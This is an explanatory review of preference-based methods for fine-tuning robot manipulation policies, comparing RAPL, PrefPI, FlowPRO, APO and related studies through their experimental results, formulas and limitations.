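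The simulated test differed from the hardware one in several ways that probably helped RAPL. The policy trained by reinforcement learning and received the exact positions of the objects. RAPL also compared each rollout with the closest of 10 expert videos, which would add to the human work if a person had to demonstrate the task for them. Tian and colleagues used the true formula to choose videos for ranking so that good, middling and bad behaviour were about equally common. A real user doesn't have that formula and may rank the same three videos differently on another day.

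They also measured how well each learned reward followed the true one, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. Across 100 videos, RAPL averaged 0.59 on the pushing task and 0.61 on a version with more objects on the table, compared with 0.38 and 0.26 for the standard reward model. When the encoder trained on videos of a Franka arm and then scored videos of a Kuka arm, the correlation was still 0.47, so a user's rankings may be partly reusable on a new robot.

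These correlations compare rewards from moment to moment within a video, but a preference pair depends on which of two videos has the higher total reward. If the totals were also correlated at 0.6 and were normally distributed, RAPL would order about 71% of random pairs correctly. About 58 of 200 synthetic labels would be wrong, mostly for pairs of similar videos. Tian and colleagues don't report how often the synthetic rankings agreed with the user on the real robot, which would measure their quality most directly.

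### When a few labels spread their mistakes

The 200 synthetic rankings contain no information about the user beyond what is in the original 20. If the good videos in those 20 happened to have the bag on the left of the table, the encoder could treat that as part of the preference and favour attempts with the arm on the left. These errors would be systematic, so more synthetic rankings would only repeat them.

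*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of both the benefit and the danger. Its method also uses optimal transport to expand a few labels, matching unlabelled clips with labelled ones and copying the preferences across. But its video encoder is trained on recordings of everyday human activities and isn't retrained for the user. A reward model trained on all the labels then guides reinforcement learning on recorded data.

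With 10 labelled pairs, the average success rate on four simulated manipulation tasks was 31.0% without expansion and 67.6% with it. Labelling the additional pairs correctly gave 80.1%, so the expansion achieved about three quarters of the possible gain. An older method, SURF, uses the reward model's own predictions as new labels. It reached 51.0% on the same tasks, but on one simulated hopping-robot task it reduced the score from 36.5 to 9.3. Training with the true reward scored 87.5 on that task. Luu and colleagues suggest that inaccurate predictions became training labels and reinforced themselves.

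They also tested their method on a real arm. They extended five human labels for lifting a banana to 2,000 unlabelled pairs, and ten for opening a drawer to 3,000. Success rose from 50% to 80% on the banana task and from 50% to 70% on the drawer task, but each figure comes from only 10 attempts. *RoboLab* (2026) calculates that 10 attempts give a margin of error of about 30 points either way when the success rate is near 50%.

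A newer approach starts with scores from a general-purpose model and uses human labels to correct them. In *CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), one expert compared 100 pairs of recordings from a humanoid robot, considering how smoothly it moved, how cleanly it grasped and how safely it made contact, as well as whether it succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 generated 12 possible sequences of scores for each recording, and the researchers kept those whose totals best agreed with the expert's comparisons. They trained a reward model on these sequences and used it to label action chunks as good or bad in every later rollout.

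After two rounds of fine-tuning on demonstrations and labelled rollouts, the robot's success rate rose from 70% to 98% for inserting a bottle into a carrier and from 53% to 96% for passing a plate between hands. With 100 attempts per task, gains this large are well beyond chance. The tests measured only success, so they don't show whether the robot also moved more smoothly or safely. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of the method, but both used the corrected scores, so it's also unclear how much the expert's 100 comparisons contributed.

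### One user, one camera, one way of doing it well

*What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAPL with simulated users only and left real feedback, noisy rankings and multiple users to future work. The 2024 hardware test added real feedback but still aligned each policy with a single user's wishes. If two people in a household want the cup held differently, each needs their own rankings, encoder and fine-tuned policy. Pooling their rankings would produce contradictory training data.

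RAPL also needs a preferred video to compare attempts against. If the starting policy sometimes uses the handle, the user can choose one of its own attempts. Otherwise, someone has to demonstrate the behaviour, though DPO would also have no good attempts to favour in that case. Matching works best when there is one good way to do the task. An attempt that holds the opposite edge of the bag is just as acceptable, but it may look different enough from the preferred video to score badly.

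The preference must also be visible in the images. A camera can show where the gripper touches the bag, but a firm grip on the edge may look the same as a gentle one. The user ranking the videos would have the same trouble telling them apart, so more rankings wouldn't help.

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested in simulation whether a user can get a robot to follow a preference as simple as "use the handle" just by stating it in the prompt. The 37 preferences tested covered motion, such as keeping away from the stove; how to handle an object, such as picking it up by its handle; and which object to choose. The benchmark scores each attempt on how well it satisfies the preference, with partial credit, but gives zero if the robot fails the task.

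Without further training, π0.5 completed every task that came with a handling preference but averaged only 25 out of 100 for satisfying the preference. Li and colleagues measured a score of 77 after fine-tuning the model on demonstrations of the preferred behaviour. In unfamiliar layouts, the fine-tuned model scored 27, mainly because it completed only 29% of the tasks. When it completed a task, it usually satisfied the preference too.

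These results show that a policy may ignore a preference even when the user can put it into words, so a developer may still need training data for it. The policies learned from demonstrations, so the results don't show whether preference pairs would work better. The drop in unfamiliar layouts also matters for RAPL, which Tian and colleagues tested on the same three tasks that the user had ranked. They didn't test whether a policy that learned to lift one cup by its handle would do the same with a different cup in another kitchen.

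## Repeated human selection from the policy's own attempts: PrefPI

RAPL can teach a policy to lift a cup by its handle only if the policy sometimes does so already or somebody supplies a video of it. Any method that ranks a policy's own attempts has a similar limit. If a robot always carries a cube 10 centimetres above the table, nobody can mark a 20-centimetre carry as preferred, because no recording contains one.

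Human demonstrations can supply the missing behaviour. *PrefPI* (preference-guided policy iteration; Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) aims to do without them by repeating the selection. The user picks the highest carries in a batch, training shifts the policy towards higher carries, and the next batch contains higher ones to pick from.

### Behaviours too rare to label

Rho and colleagues define a policy's effective support as the behaviours it produces with more than some small probability. Behaviour outside this support may be possible but is too rare to expect in a batch.

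The real robot initially lifted a cube to a maximum height of 10.7 centimetres on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.9 centimetres. After three rounds, the policy's average was 19.8 centimetres. If the initial heights were normally distributed, about one attempt in 1,100 would reach that height, and a first batch of 50 attempts would have only about a 4% chance of including one.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes the same limit for language models. Collecting preferences on the current model's output exposes ranking errors that older data can miss, but what the model produces still limits training. PrefPI tests how much that output can change from one round to the next.

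### One round of PrefPI

Each round has four steps:

1. The robot makes a batch of $N$ attempts.
2. The user selects the best $m$. In the π0.5 experiments, this selection covers only the successful attempts.
3. One network trains in two modes, which Rho and colleagues call branches. The unconditional branch receives the ordinary instruction and learns from the successful attempts of all rounds so far. The preferred branch receives the same instruction with a marker word in front and learns from the selected attempts.
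4. When the robot next acts, the software combines the two branches to push its movements towards the preferred ones.

Both branches learn by imitation, so no attempt serves as a rejected example in the loss. The contrast comes in the fourth step, through a technique from image generation called classifier-free guidance. At each denoising step, a flow-matching policy predicts a velocity with each branch and uses

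$$v = v_{\text{all}} + w\,(v_{\text{pref}} - v_{\text{all}})$$

where $v_{\text{all}}$ comes from the unconditional branch, $v_{\text{pref}}$ from the preferred branch, and $w$ is the guidance strength. With $w = 0$ the policy ignores the selection, and with $w = 1$ it imitates the selected attempts. Rho and colleagues used $w = 5$ for π0.5, which goes well past them. If the two branches predict 2 and 3 for some part of the movement, the guided policy uses 7.

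Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) had already used guidance this way with numerical rewards in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*. They found that increasing the guidance strength $w$, which a developer can change without retraining, improves performance only up to a point, after which performance breaks down.

### Why choosing the best few preserves the user's order

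Suppose a robot carries a cube at heights of 9, 10, 11, 12 and 14 centimetres in five attempts, and a user who likes high carries keeps two. The user picks 12 and 14 without measuring the heights, and would pick the same two attempts if the last height were 40. This one selection doesn't show which of the two the user liked more, but over many batches the user selects the better attempts more often.

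Let $F$ be the share of the policy's attempts that the user likes no more than a given one. That attempt makes the top $m$ if at most $m-1$ of the other $N-1$ beat it, which happens with probability

$$g(F) = \sum_{j=0}^{m-1} \binom{N-1}{j} (1-F)^j F^{N-1-j}$$

For two places in a batch of five, this gives:

| Share of attempts that this one matches or beats | Chance of selection |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3% |
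| 50% | 31% |
| 70% | 65% |
| 90% | 95% |

The chance of selection never falls as $F$ rises, so selection preserves the user's order without scores. In theory, guidance multiplies the original probability of each attempt by $g^w$. An attempt at the 90% level is about three times as likely to be selected as a median one, so with $w = 5$ guidance gives it about 250 times the median attempt's weight.

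Rho and colleagues prove that raising $w$ can't lower the average preference of the resulting attempts. The proof assumes that the user has one consistent order of preference and that the unconditional branch matches the current policy exactly. In practice, that branch learns from all earlier successes, which keeps its behaviour varied but breaks the second assumption. The proof covers only the user's preference, so raising $w$ may still lower the success rate.

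The theory explains how rare behaviours become common, but multiplying probabilities can't create a behaviour whose probability is zero. Whether the policy can learn movements it has never made depends on how the network extrapolates, which can be tested only by experiment.

### Results on a real arm

In the hardware tests, a WidowX arm had to pick up a red cube and put it on a plate. π0.5 failed every time without further training, so Rho and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 100 demonstrations. They then steered it towards each of three preferences separately.

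| Preference | Attempts per round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the cube higher | 50 | 10.7 to 19.8 cm after 150 labelled attempts |
| Finish sooner | 30 | 19.8 to 10.8 seconds after 150 labelled attempts |
| Throw the cube farther | 30 | about 4.5 times the original distance |

Success stayed above 90% for most rounds. Three further rounds of the height experiment added only 0.6 centimetres, so most of the gain came early.

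Selection alone probably doesn't explain the gain in height. A policy that perfectly copied the top 40% of its attempts in each of three successive rounds would reproduce the best 6.4% of its original attempts. If heights were normally distributed, those attempts would average about 16.4 centimetres, compared with the 19.8 that PrefPI reached.

### Results on LIBERO and the cost in reliability

In simulation, Rho and colleagues steered a version of π0.5 already trained on LIBERO. Each round had 40 attempts and kept the top 40% of the successes, so at most 16. Speed rose by about 25% to 38% on three tasks within ten rounds, or 400 attempts. A bowl's maximum height rose by 65% within 320 attempts, and the robot pushed a plate 106% farther in the preferred direction within 200. These results average three training runs. (The paper's introduction gives larger changes, from about 15 to 37 centimetres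 in height and from 4 to 12 sideways, without explaining the difference.)

The new paths lay mostly outside the region the initial policy had visited. In most experiments, the success rate stayed above 90% in the early rounds, which produced about half of the total shift. Stronger steering lowered it by 20% to 30%.

The selection rule may contribute to this drop. Suppose 20 of 40 attempts carry the bowl low and succeed 95% of the time, while the other 20 carry it high and succeed 70% of the time. The batch then contains 19 low successes and 14 high ones. The top 40% of the successes is 13 attempts, all high. The ranking includes only successful attempts, so the high carries' failures don't count against them. A developer who values reliability could stop after the early rounds or use a smaller $w$.

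### Preferences that a program could measure

Rho and colleagues present PrefPI as a way to learn from a user, but their paper describes no human raters. In the LIBERO height experiment, software ranked successful attempts by the bowl's greatest height while the robot was holding it. The other preferences also have direct measures, such as completion time, sideways displacement or throwing distance. A final set of experiments used task success. The results therefore show what PrefPI can do with consistent labels, but not how well it works with a person's choices.

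People are less consistent. *FARPLS* (2024) tested an interface for comparing robot videos in a user study. The 21 people who used a plain version of the interface gave the same answer to a repeated pair 79% of the time, and 14 of them overlooked contact force.

A measured preference also never changes. Someone who wants the cube to clear a box may prefer 20 centimetres to 10 but have no use for 30, whereas a height score always ranks the higher carry first. Users can also change what they look for as a robot improves. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), people compared attempts at folding shorts. In early rounds, their labels mostly concerned whether each fold happened, and later they shifted to wrinkles and the final alignment.

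Some qualities have no simple measure, so somebody has to judge them by eye. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to peel fruit and vegetables. An expert labelled the thickness of the peel twice per second of video and scored each whole peel for continuity, smoothness and defects, which the thickness labels couldn't capture. Fine-tuning on the combined scores improved performance by up to 40%, although each comparison had only five trials. PrefPI has no comparable test on such a quality.

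### FDPP and the comparison at equal label budgets

FDPP, by Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025), fits a reward model to pairwise labels and then trains a diffusion policy against it by reinforcement learning, as developers of language models did before DPO. In its simulated block-pushing task, a person was given an area that the robot should avoid, then compared 1,024 pairs of single moments and marked the better one in each. Training included a penalty for straying from the original policy. The robot learned to avoid the area, but its success rate fell from 98% to 90% and attempts took about twice as many steps.

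Rho and colleagues compared PrefPI with FDPP and three other methods on RoboMimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The three other methods were filtered imitation, which trains on the selected attempts without guidance; DPO on pairs of high-ranked and low-ranked attempts; and DSRL, which leaves the diffusion policy unchanged and learns which starting noise to give it. They gave every method the same number of labelled attempts, with fresh labels in each round, and averaged the results over five training runs.

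PrefPI produced the largest shift on two of the three tasks, which were moving a can's final position in a chosen direction and finishing sooner. DPO had some effect on all three, but always a smaller one than PrefPI. Filtered imitation and DSRL changed little.

On the third task, the preferred behavior was a larger detour on the way to an object. FDPP took a larger detour than PrefPI and succeeded more often, while PrefPI's success rate fell to about 30%. But FDPP did worse than PrefPI on the other two tasks and barely improved the speed. All the methods used the same number of labels, but FDPP needed more robot time. It made about twice as many attempts as the others because its reinforcement learning required 50 more in each round.

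The DPO result depends on how Rho and colleagues stabilised the loss, and a different version of DPO might shift the policy more or less. The unmodified loss was unstable, a problem related to the weakness that Wu and colleagues describe in FlowPRO, so Rho and colleagues limited how much a rejected attempt could contribute.

Guidance made little difference when the desired behaviour was already common. In a second comparison, the starting policies succeeded in about half their attempts, and attempts were labelled only by whether they succeeded. PrefPI and filtered imitation did best, with filtered imitation slightly ahead on two of the three tasks. A developer who only wants to increase a behaviour that the policy already shows half the time may not need PrefPI.

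### Variety in the starting policy

The detour task was probably hard for PrefPI because the starting policy's detours hardly varied. Over 250 attempts, they averaged 1.90 centimetres with a standard deviation of 0.022, or 1.1% of the average, compared with 27% in the hardware height experiment. The best attempts in a batch therefore differed from the rest by fractions of a millimetre, so guidance had little difference to amplify.

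Rho and colleagues tested this explanation on the LIBERO bowl task. They trained two starting policies, each on 100 synthetic demonstrations with heights centred on 15 centimetres. The heights ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 centimetres for one policy and from 14 to 16 for the other. PrefPI raised the height reached by the policy trained on the wider range to about 24 centimetres, with success above 85%. The other policy reached only about 20 centimetres, and its success fell to roughly 50%.

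This is strong evidence that variety matters, since everything else was the same. It also means that repeated selection only loosens the limit set by the starting policy. A developer can estimate the room for improvement by measuring the spread of a first batch of attempts before collecting labels.

### Fresh labels and stored labels

A label on an old attempt can become misleading as the policy changes. A 13-centimetre carry may be among the best attempts in the first round and among the worst in the third. If it stayed in the preferred set, it would push the policy back towards worse attempts. For π0.5, PrefPI keeps only the latest 40 preferred attempts, which is two and a half rounds at 16 per round. It keeps old successes indefinitely, but only for the unconditional branch.

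Learned rewards go out of date too. In the block-pushing task of Chen, Jha and colleagues, the reward stayed near zero in places the sampled attempts hadn't reached, so it gave no useful guidance there. Rho and colleagues therefore updated FDPP's reward model in every round of their comparison. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had already found, on games and simulated robots, that collecting comparisons throughout training improved performance and stopped the policy from exploiting flaws in the learned reward.

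The RoboMimic comparison doesn't measure how much fresh labels helped, because every method received them. Their value probably depends on how much the policy changes during training. GRAPE, for instance, gained little after its first round. Fresh labels require the user to come back after every round of training, whereas a developer can collect stored labels in one sitting.

### Choosing from a batch or judging pairs

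Selecting 20 of 50 attempts implies a preference for each of the 20 over each of the other 30, giving 600 pairs. At the start of the hardware tests, the videos were about 20 seconds long. At that length, watching all 50 once takes about 17 minutes, while judging the 600 pairs separately would take over three hours, even with both videos playing side by side.

Nobody would need to judge all 600 pairs, because many of the answers follow from others. An efficient sorting procedure could rank the whole batch with roughly 220 comparisons, in about 75 minutes. There are about 47 trillion ways to choose 20 attempts from 50, so one selection produces 600 pairs but carries at most as much information as about 45 independent yes-or-no answers.

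The 17 minutes are a lower bound for batch selection because a person also has to remember or replay earlier videos, especially those near the cut-off. Gentleness is harder to compare across 50 videos than height, which is easy to note down. PrefPI's tests involved no raters, so there are no measured times for its selections.

*FARPLS* measured how long people take to compare a pair. With the plain interface, they took about 12 seconds per pair for clips of at most 8 seconds. An interface that highlighted collisions and other key moments raised consistency from 79% to 89%, but it also raised the time to about 16 seconds. Contractors in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues needed only 3 to 5 seconds because their clips lasted 1 or 2 seconds. Clips that short wouldn't work for a preference about a whole attempt, such as how soon the robot finishes.

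Other research supports judging several items together. In *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (2022), Zhang, Carroll and colleagues let people select groups of similar images and rank the groups. On two simulated tasks, pairwise labels took about 2.5 and 7 times as much human time to reach the same performance. However, most of the labelling was simulated, and the items were still images, which are much quicker to inspect than videos. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that ranked lists, built from simple comparisons, also outperformed separate pairs with fewer judgements.

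Asking several questions about each pair also saves time. Torne and colleagues had people compare two robot videos on several criteria, such as speed, hygiene and damage to a piece of toast. For the toast task, 295 pairs produced 1,477 labels. Each label took a little over half as long to collect as a single overall preference, because people could give several labels after one viewing. The separate labels also show whether an attempt won for its speed or its care, which PrefPI's top-20 selection doesn't record.

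## Human corrections as preferred examples: FlowPRO and Action Preference Optimization

PrefPI moves a policy towards a rare behaviour one batch at a time. A person who takes over the controls can demonstrate that behaviour straight away, even if the policy has never produced it. If a robot is about to jam a plug against a socket, for example, an operator can stop it and insert the plug properly. The robot's movement becomes the rejected example and the operator's becomes the preferred one.

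FlowPRO, released in June 2026, turns such corrections into pairs that start from the same state. Action Preference Optimization, released a year earlier, labels single actions as desirable or undesirable instead of pairing them.

### Rewinding a failed attempt

By the time an operator notices a mistake, the robot has usually left the situation where it happened. Wu and colleagues therefore have an operator with a virtual-reality headset and two hand controllers watch the policy run and trigger a rollback when they see an error or danger. The arms then return to a position the operator chooses from just before the mistake.

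The robot can return its arms to their earlier positions, but it can't stand a fallen bottle back up. The headset therefore shows the camera image from the earlier moment so the operator can rearrange the objects to match. The operator then steers the arms through that part of the task.

Suppose the operator stops the robot after 12 seconds, with a container wedged in its slot, and rolls back to the eighth second. The four seconds before the stop become the rejected recording, and the operator's demonstration becomes the preferred one. The first eight seconds, which went well, aren't part of the pair.

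### Filling in the missing half of each pair

FlowPRO trains on action chunks of 50 commands, or one second of movement, and needs both a preferred and a rejected chunk for every state it uses. The robot's and the operator's recordings share only their first state. Every later state comes with only one of the two chunks, a rejected one if it is from the robot's recording or a preferred one if it is from the operator's.

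For a state on the robot's failed path, the rejected chunk is what the robot did next. To build a preferred chunk, the software finds the most similar moment on the operator's path and looks 35 commands ahead of it. It then connects the robot's current position $P_0$ to that later point $P_3$ with a cubic Bézier curve, a smooth path defined by four points:

$$B(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{3}{k}\, t^{k}\, (1-t)^{3-k}\, P_k, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

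$P_1$ lies halfway between the curve's two ends. $P_2$ lies just behind $P_3$ along the operator's direction of motion, so the curve joins the operator's path without a kink. If the gripper starts 2 centimetres to the side of the operator's path and $P_3$ is 4 centimetres further along, the gripper is within about 0.6 centimetres of the path by the curve's midpoint. The last 15 commands copy the operator.

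FlowPRO uses the same chunk as both preferred and rejected for states on the operator's path and for the original demonstrations. These pairs provide no contrast, so only ordinary imitation and a penalty for drifting from the reference policy remain. All the contrast in training therefore comes from pairs in which the first 70% of the preferred chunk is synthetic.

Wu and colleagues give several reasons to trust these chunks. The curves usually span a few millimetres to a centimetre, so the arm has little chance of hitting anything along them. The software also never starts a curve in the last second before the operator's stop, when the arm may be about to hit something. In their tests, they found no failure they could trace to the synthetic movements.

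A collision-free path can still be wrong for the scene, because the software measures similarity by the gripper's position, angle and opening, but not by where the objects are. If the gripper misses a grape and closes beside it, and the operator takes more than a second to react, the closest match may be a moment when the operator's gripper had already closed around the grape. The preferred chunk would then move the empty gripper towards the bowl. This label error would be systematic, affecting every missed grasp of that kind.

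*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a similar trade-off. Its method assumes that an operator who corrects an action now would make the same correction in each of the next several predicted states. A longer horizon covers more of the dangerous states ahead but makes the labels less reliable.

### Results on four two-armed tasks

Wu and colleagues tested FlowPRO on a two-armed robot. It had to put cosmetics containers into a holder, press a cap onto a pen in mid-air, plug a USB lamp into a power strip, and unzip a pencil case, put a pen in it and zip it up again. The starting policies had trained on 298 to 773 demonstrations per task. Over three rounds, operators added 100 corrections for the containers, 161 for the pen cap, 90 for the plug and 136 for the pencil case.

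The table gives final success rates for π0.5. Each is an average over three training seeds, with 100 attempts per seed.

| Method | Containers | Pen cap | USB plug | Pencil case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 86% | 86% | 82% | 85% | 84.8% |
| DAgger-Buffered | 93% | 92% | 89% | 87% | 90.3% |
| PI0.6* | 92% | 94% | 93% | 88% | 91.8% |
| TPO | 95% | 93% | 91% | 90% | 92.3% |
| FlowPRO | 99% | 99% | 95% | 93% | 96.5% |

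DAgger adds the corrections to the demonstrations and trains the policy to imitate both. DAgger-Buffered does the same but draws 70% to 80% of each training batch from the newest corrections, as FlowPRO does. This change alone accounts for almost half of FlowPRO's lead over DAgger. A developer who already collects corrections could make this change without using preferences.

The row labelled PI0.6* reports a simplified version of a method from Physical Intelligence. The original trains a model to estimate how good each action was. Wu and colleagues instead tagged the operator's recordings as "improved" and the robot's as "not improved", then gave the policy the "improved" tag at run time to get improved actions. The comparison shows that using these labels in FlowPRO's loss worked better than using them as tags, but it doesn't test the original method.

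FlowPRO also led on all four tasks with π0, an older VLA, averaging 95.5%. Some of the gaps are small, such as its 2-point lead over PI0.6* on the USB plug, which is about one standard error. But it came first in all eight combinations of task and policy, which would be unlikely if the methods were equally good. It was also the fastest in all eight. With π0.5, it packed the containers in 17 seconds on average, compared with 30 for DAgger.

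A separate test on the containers measured what the rejected examples added. After one round, a policy trained only to imitate the preferred chunks succeeded in 90% of attempts from familiar starting positions and 75% from unfamiliar ones. The full method reached 94% and 91%. With 100 attempts per result, the 4-point gap from familiar positions could easily be chance, but the 16-point gap from unfamiliar ones is about three standard errors. Rejected examples seem to help most where the policy has few good examples to follow.

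The choice of loss mattered even more. Training with plain DPO on the same data gave success rates of only 13% and 5%, because it made the operator's actions less likely along with the robot's.

### Single states or whole recordings

In the table, TPO uses the same corrections and stabilised loss as FlowPRO, but compares whole recordings instead of single states. FlowPRO beat it by 3 to 7 points in every combination. Wu and colleagues argue that a label on a long recording gives each state only a weak signal.

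However, FlowPRO and TPO differ in more than the unit. TPO skipped some states to fit whole recordings into memory. FlowPRO's synthetic chunks also show how to get from the failed path back to a good one, which neither original recording contains. The gap could come from any of these differences. The TPO policy also learned from human corrections, so its result doesn't show how corrections compare with rankings of the policy's own attempts.

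Other evidence favours the finer comparison. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, learned a score for a robot arm's behaviour from 876 corrections that 120 people gave during pick-and-place tasks, then used the score to infer where each person wanted the object to go. The error, measured as a KL divergence (zero for a perfect match), was about 0.07 when training compared matching moments of the planned and corrected movements, and 0.70 when it compared whole movements. The experiment didn't train a robot policy on the result.

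### Desirable and undesirable actions without pairs

FlowPRO needs an operator who can restore the scene. In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) consider this requirement a major obstacle because many actions are irreversible. They first called their method HAPO, then shortened the name to Action Preference Optimization (APO) for the NeurIPS version, *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization*.

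In APO, the operator takes over without a rollback, and the task continues from where the robot is. The software marks the policy's last 10 actions before the takeover as undesirable. It marks all other actions as desirable, whether the operator or the policy took them.

Each action then contributes to training on its own. Let $r$ be the log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy for that action, and let $z$ measure how far the policy has drifted from the reference overall. Training raises the value

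$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(r - z) & \text{if the action is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(z - r) & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

Because the actions don't come in pairs, the loss compares each one with the general drift $z$. It pushes the change in an action's likelihood above $z$ if the action is desirable and below $z$ if it is undesirable. This loss comes from KTO, a method for training language models on single answers labeled good or bad.

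KTO uses fixed values for the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, but APO adjusts them for each action. This addresses a problem with token policies such as OpenVLA. A token next to the correct one moves the arm almost correctly, but the token probabilities treat it as just as wrong as any other. Xia and colleagues therefore convert the tokens back into movements and measure how far the policy's prediction is from the recorded action. If $w$ is an action's share of the total error in its batch, the weights are

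$$\lambda_D = 1 - e^{-\beta_D w}, \qquad \lambda_U = e^{-\beta_U w}$$

where $\beta_D$ and $\beta_U$ are positive settings. Desirable actions get more weight when the policy is still far from them, and undesirable actions get more weight when the policy is still close to them.

### What APO changed

Xia and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA on four simulated tasks, including making coffee and stacking blocks. They collected 50 attempts per task in which an operator could intervene.

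| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40.5% |
| DAgger | 39.0% |
| Sirius (imitation with extra weight on corrections) | 39.5% |
| DPO | 37.0% |
| TPO | 41.5% |
| KTO | 44.5% |
| APO | 48.0% |

The paper reports an average of 43.5% for KTO, but KTO's four task results average 44.5%. APO's gain of 7.5 points is about 1.5 standard errors if each task had 50 test attempts in total, and 2.6 if each task had 50 attempts for each of the three seeds. APO's lead over plain KTO is smaller and comes almost entirely from the coffee task.

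DPO did worst, but its rejected actions were synthetic. Xia and colleagues made them by adding random noise to the policy's predictions. Trained policies don't make that kind of random mistake, so avoiding it teaches them little. FlowPRO instead pairs real mistakes with synthetic improvements.

The results on a real robot are stronger. The task was to fit a square block onto a stick, and the policy trained on 20 attempts with interventions. Xia and colleagues tested it in the usual setting and with a different stick position, tablecloth or stick colour. Over all 80 test attempts, success rose from 31% to 56%, a difference of more than three standard errors. TPO reached 45% and DAgger 28%.

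APO also preserved more of what the policy could already do. After APO fine-tuning on 20 simulated attempts in changed scenes and 20 of the original demonstrations, the policy's average success on three original tasks rose from 39% to 45%. After DAgger, it fell to 31%. Imitating the corrections helped little or even hurt performance in these tests, whereas Wu and colleagues got good results from DAgger-Buffered. The studies used different policies, tasks and numbers of corrections, so they don't establish how useful plain imitation is.

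### When the operator's way isn't better

Both methods assume that the operator's actions are better than the robot's. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026) tested assumptions like this one with eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The researchers trained a separate policy for each task and used its estimates to score every action. The participants' corrections scored lower than ordinary demonstrations and didn't consistently bring the robot closer to success.

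Some corrections also followed a different plan from the robot's. An operator might grasp an object from the right when the robot has been learning to grasp it from the left. Both can work, but a preference pair would mark the grasp from the left as worse. If the same operator always grasps from the right, this becomes a systematic error.

A correction can also be good in one respect and careless in another. *BEE* (2026) describes human corrections as consistent along some dimensions of movement and variable along others. Operators might agree on how far to lower a plug but tilt it differently. The method predicts this variation and keeps the policy close to the corrections only along the dimensions where they are consistent. FlowPRO and APO, by contrast, label the whole movement as good.

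*PreferenceFlow* (2026) learns from interventions by comparing the operator's actions with a chunk that the policy generates from the same starting state. The comparison becomes less fair as it gets longer, because the operator can react to what happens during the movement, while the policy commits to its chunk at the start. The operator may therefore do better because of newer information rather than a better plan. Even so, the method succeeded in 90.5% of attempts on four insertion tasks, compared with 84.5% for imitating the interventions and 69% for the original policy.

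### Where the mistake began

In FlowPRO, the operator's choice of rollback point determines which of the robot's actions are rejected in training. If the operator goes back too far, the rejected recording includes actions that were fine. This does little harm if the operator repeats them, because the preferred and rejected chunks are then nearly identical and almost cancel out. But if the operator takes another route, training penalises a good approach to the object. If the operator doesn't go back far enough, the correction starts after the mistake and teaches the policy to recover from it rather than avoid it.

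APO replaces this judgement with a fixed window of 10 actions, or half a second at the 20 actions per second of its real-robot demonstrations. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to step in after progress has stalled for a while, not in response to a single bad action. The original mistake may therefore have happened well before APO's window, in which case APO marks it as desirable.

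Wang's results suggest that a developer could treat actions as increasingly suspect as the takeover approaches, rather than use a sharp cut-off. A score that fell steadily until the takeover was better at predicting when people would step in than one that first rose and then fell.

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the rollback by showing the operator what the robot is about to do. A headset draws the policy's next 30 commands in the workspace as a coloured path, and the operator takes over if the path looks wrong. The policy keeps making predictions while the operator steers, but the robot doesn't carry them out. The software pairs each of these predictions, as the rejected example, with what the robot did next from the same state. Neither half of the pair needs a synthetic curve, and nobody has to reset the scene.

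They trained policies on five episodes of early corrections, five episodes of corrections made without the preview, or two early and three late episodes. The table gives average success over four real tasks, with 25 attempts each.

| Corrections | Imitation | Preference loss |
|---|---|---|
| Without the preview, often after an error | 37% | 31% |
| With the preview, before an error | 40% | 54% |
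| Mixture | 52% | 12% |

With the preference loss, early corrections worked much better than late ones. Late corrections often begin by backing away from a mistake, and policies trained on them made about ten times as many recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong.

The mixture gave the best result for imitation and by far the worst for the preference loss. This may be because the two sets contradict each other. In similar-looking situations, late corrections favour backing away and early ones favour carrying on. A diffusion policy can imitate both, but a preference loss also makes the actions it treats as rejected less likely. Each set contained only a few episodes, so the particular episodes may also have affected the results. Even so, adding more corrections may not help if operators step in at different times.

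### Mistakes nobody interrupts

An operator may not step in because they approve of the behaviour, haven't noticed a problem or don't think it is worth correcting. FlowPRO creates no pair in any of these cases. If the arm passes a centimetre from a glass in every attempt and nobody steps in, the corrections won't teach the policy to keep further away.

APO goes further and labels the uninterrupted actions as desirable. The near miss would then count as a good example, although it would get little weight because the policy already predicts those actions accurately.

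Which behaviors get corrected therefore depends on the person watching. Wang notes that the decision to intervene is subjective and doesn't always match whether the robot is succeeding. If most operators react mainly to stalled progress, as Teegavarapu and colleagues found, the corrections will cover getting stuck more than moving too fast or too roughly. A developer who cares about rough handling would have to tell operators to interrupt it, even when the task is going to succeed.

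### New behaviour at the price of skilled work

When a person ranks two failed attempts, the policy learns which was less bad but may still have no example of success. *RedFlow* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes rankings as evaluative and corrections as corrective, because a correction shows the policy what to do instead. If a policy always catches the plug on the rim of a socket, it may need a correction to learn the task.

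The new movements don't explain all of the benefit. Jiang and colleagues compared imitation and the preference loss on the same early corrections, and average success was 14 points higher with the preference loss, a difference of about two standard errors. Together with the container test in FlowPRO, this result suggests that the rejected half of a pair helps the policy beyond what the operator's demonstration does alone.

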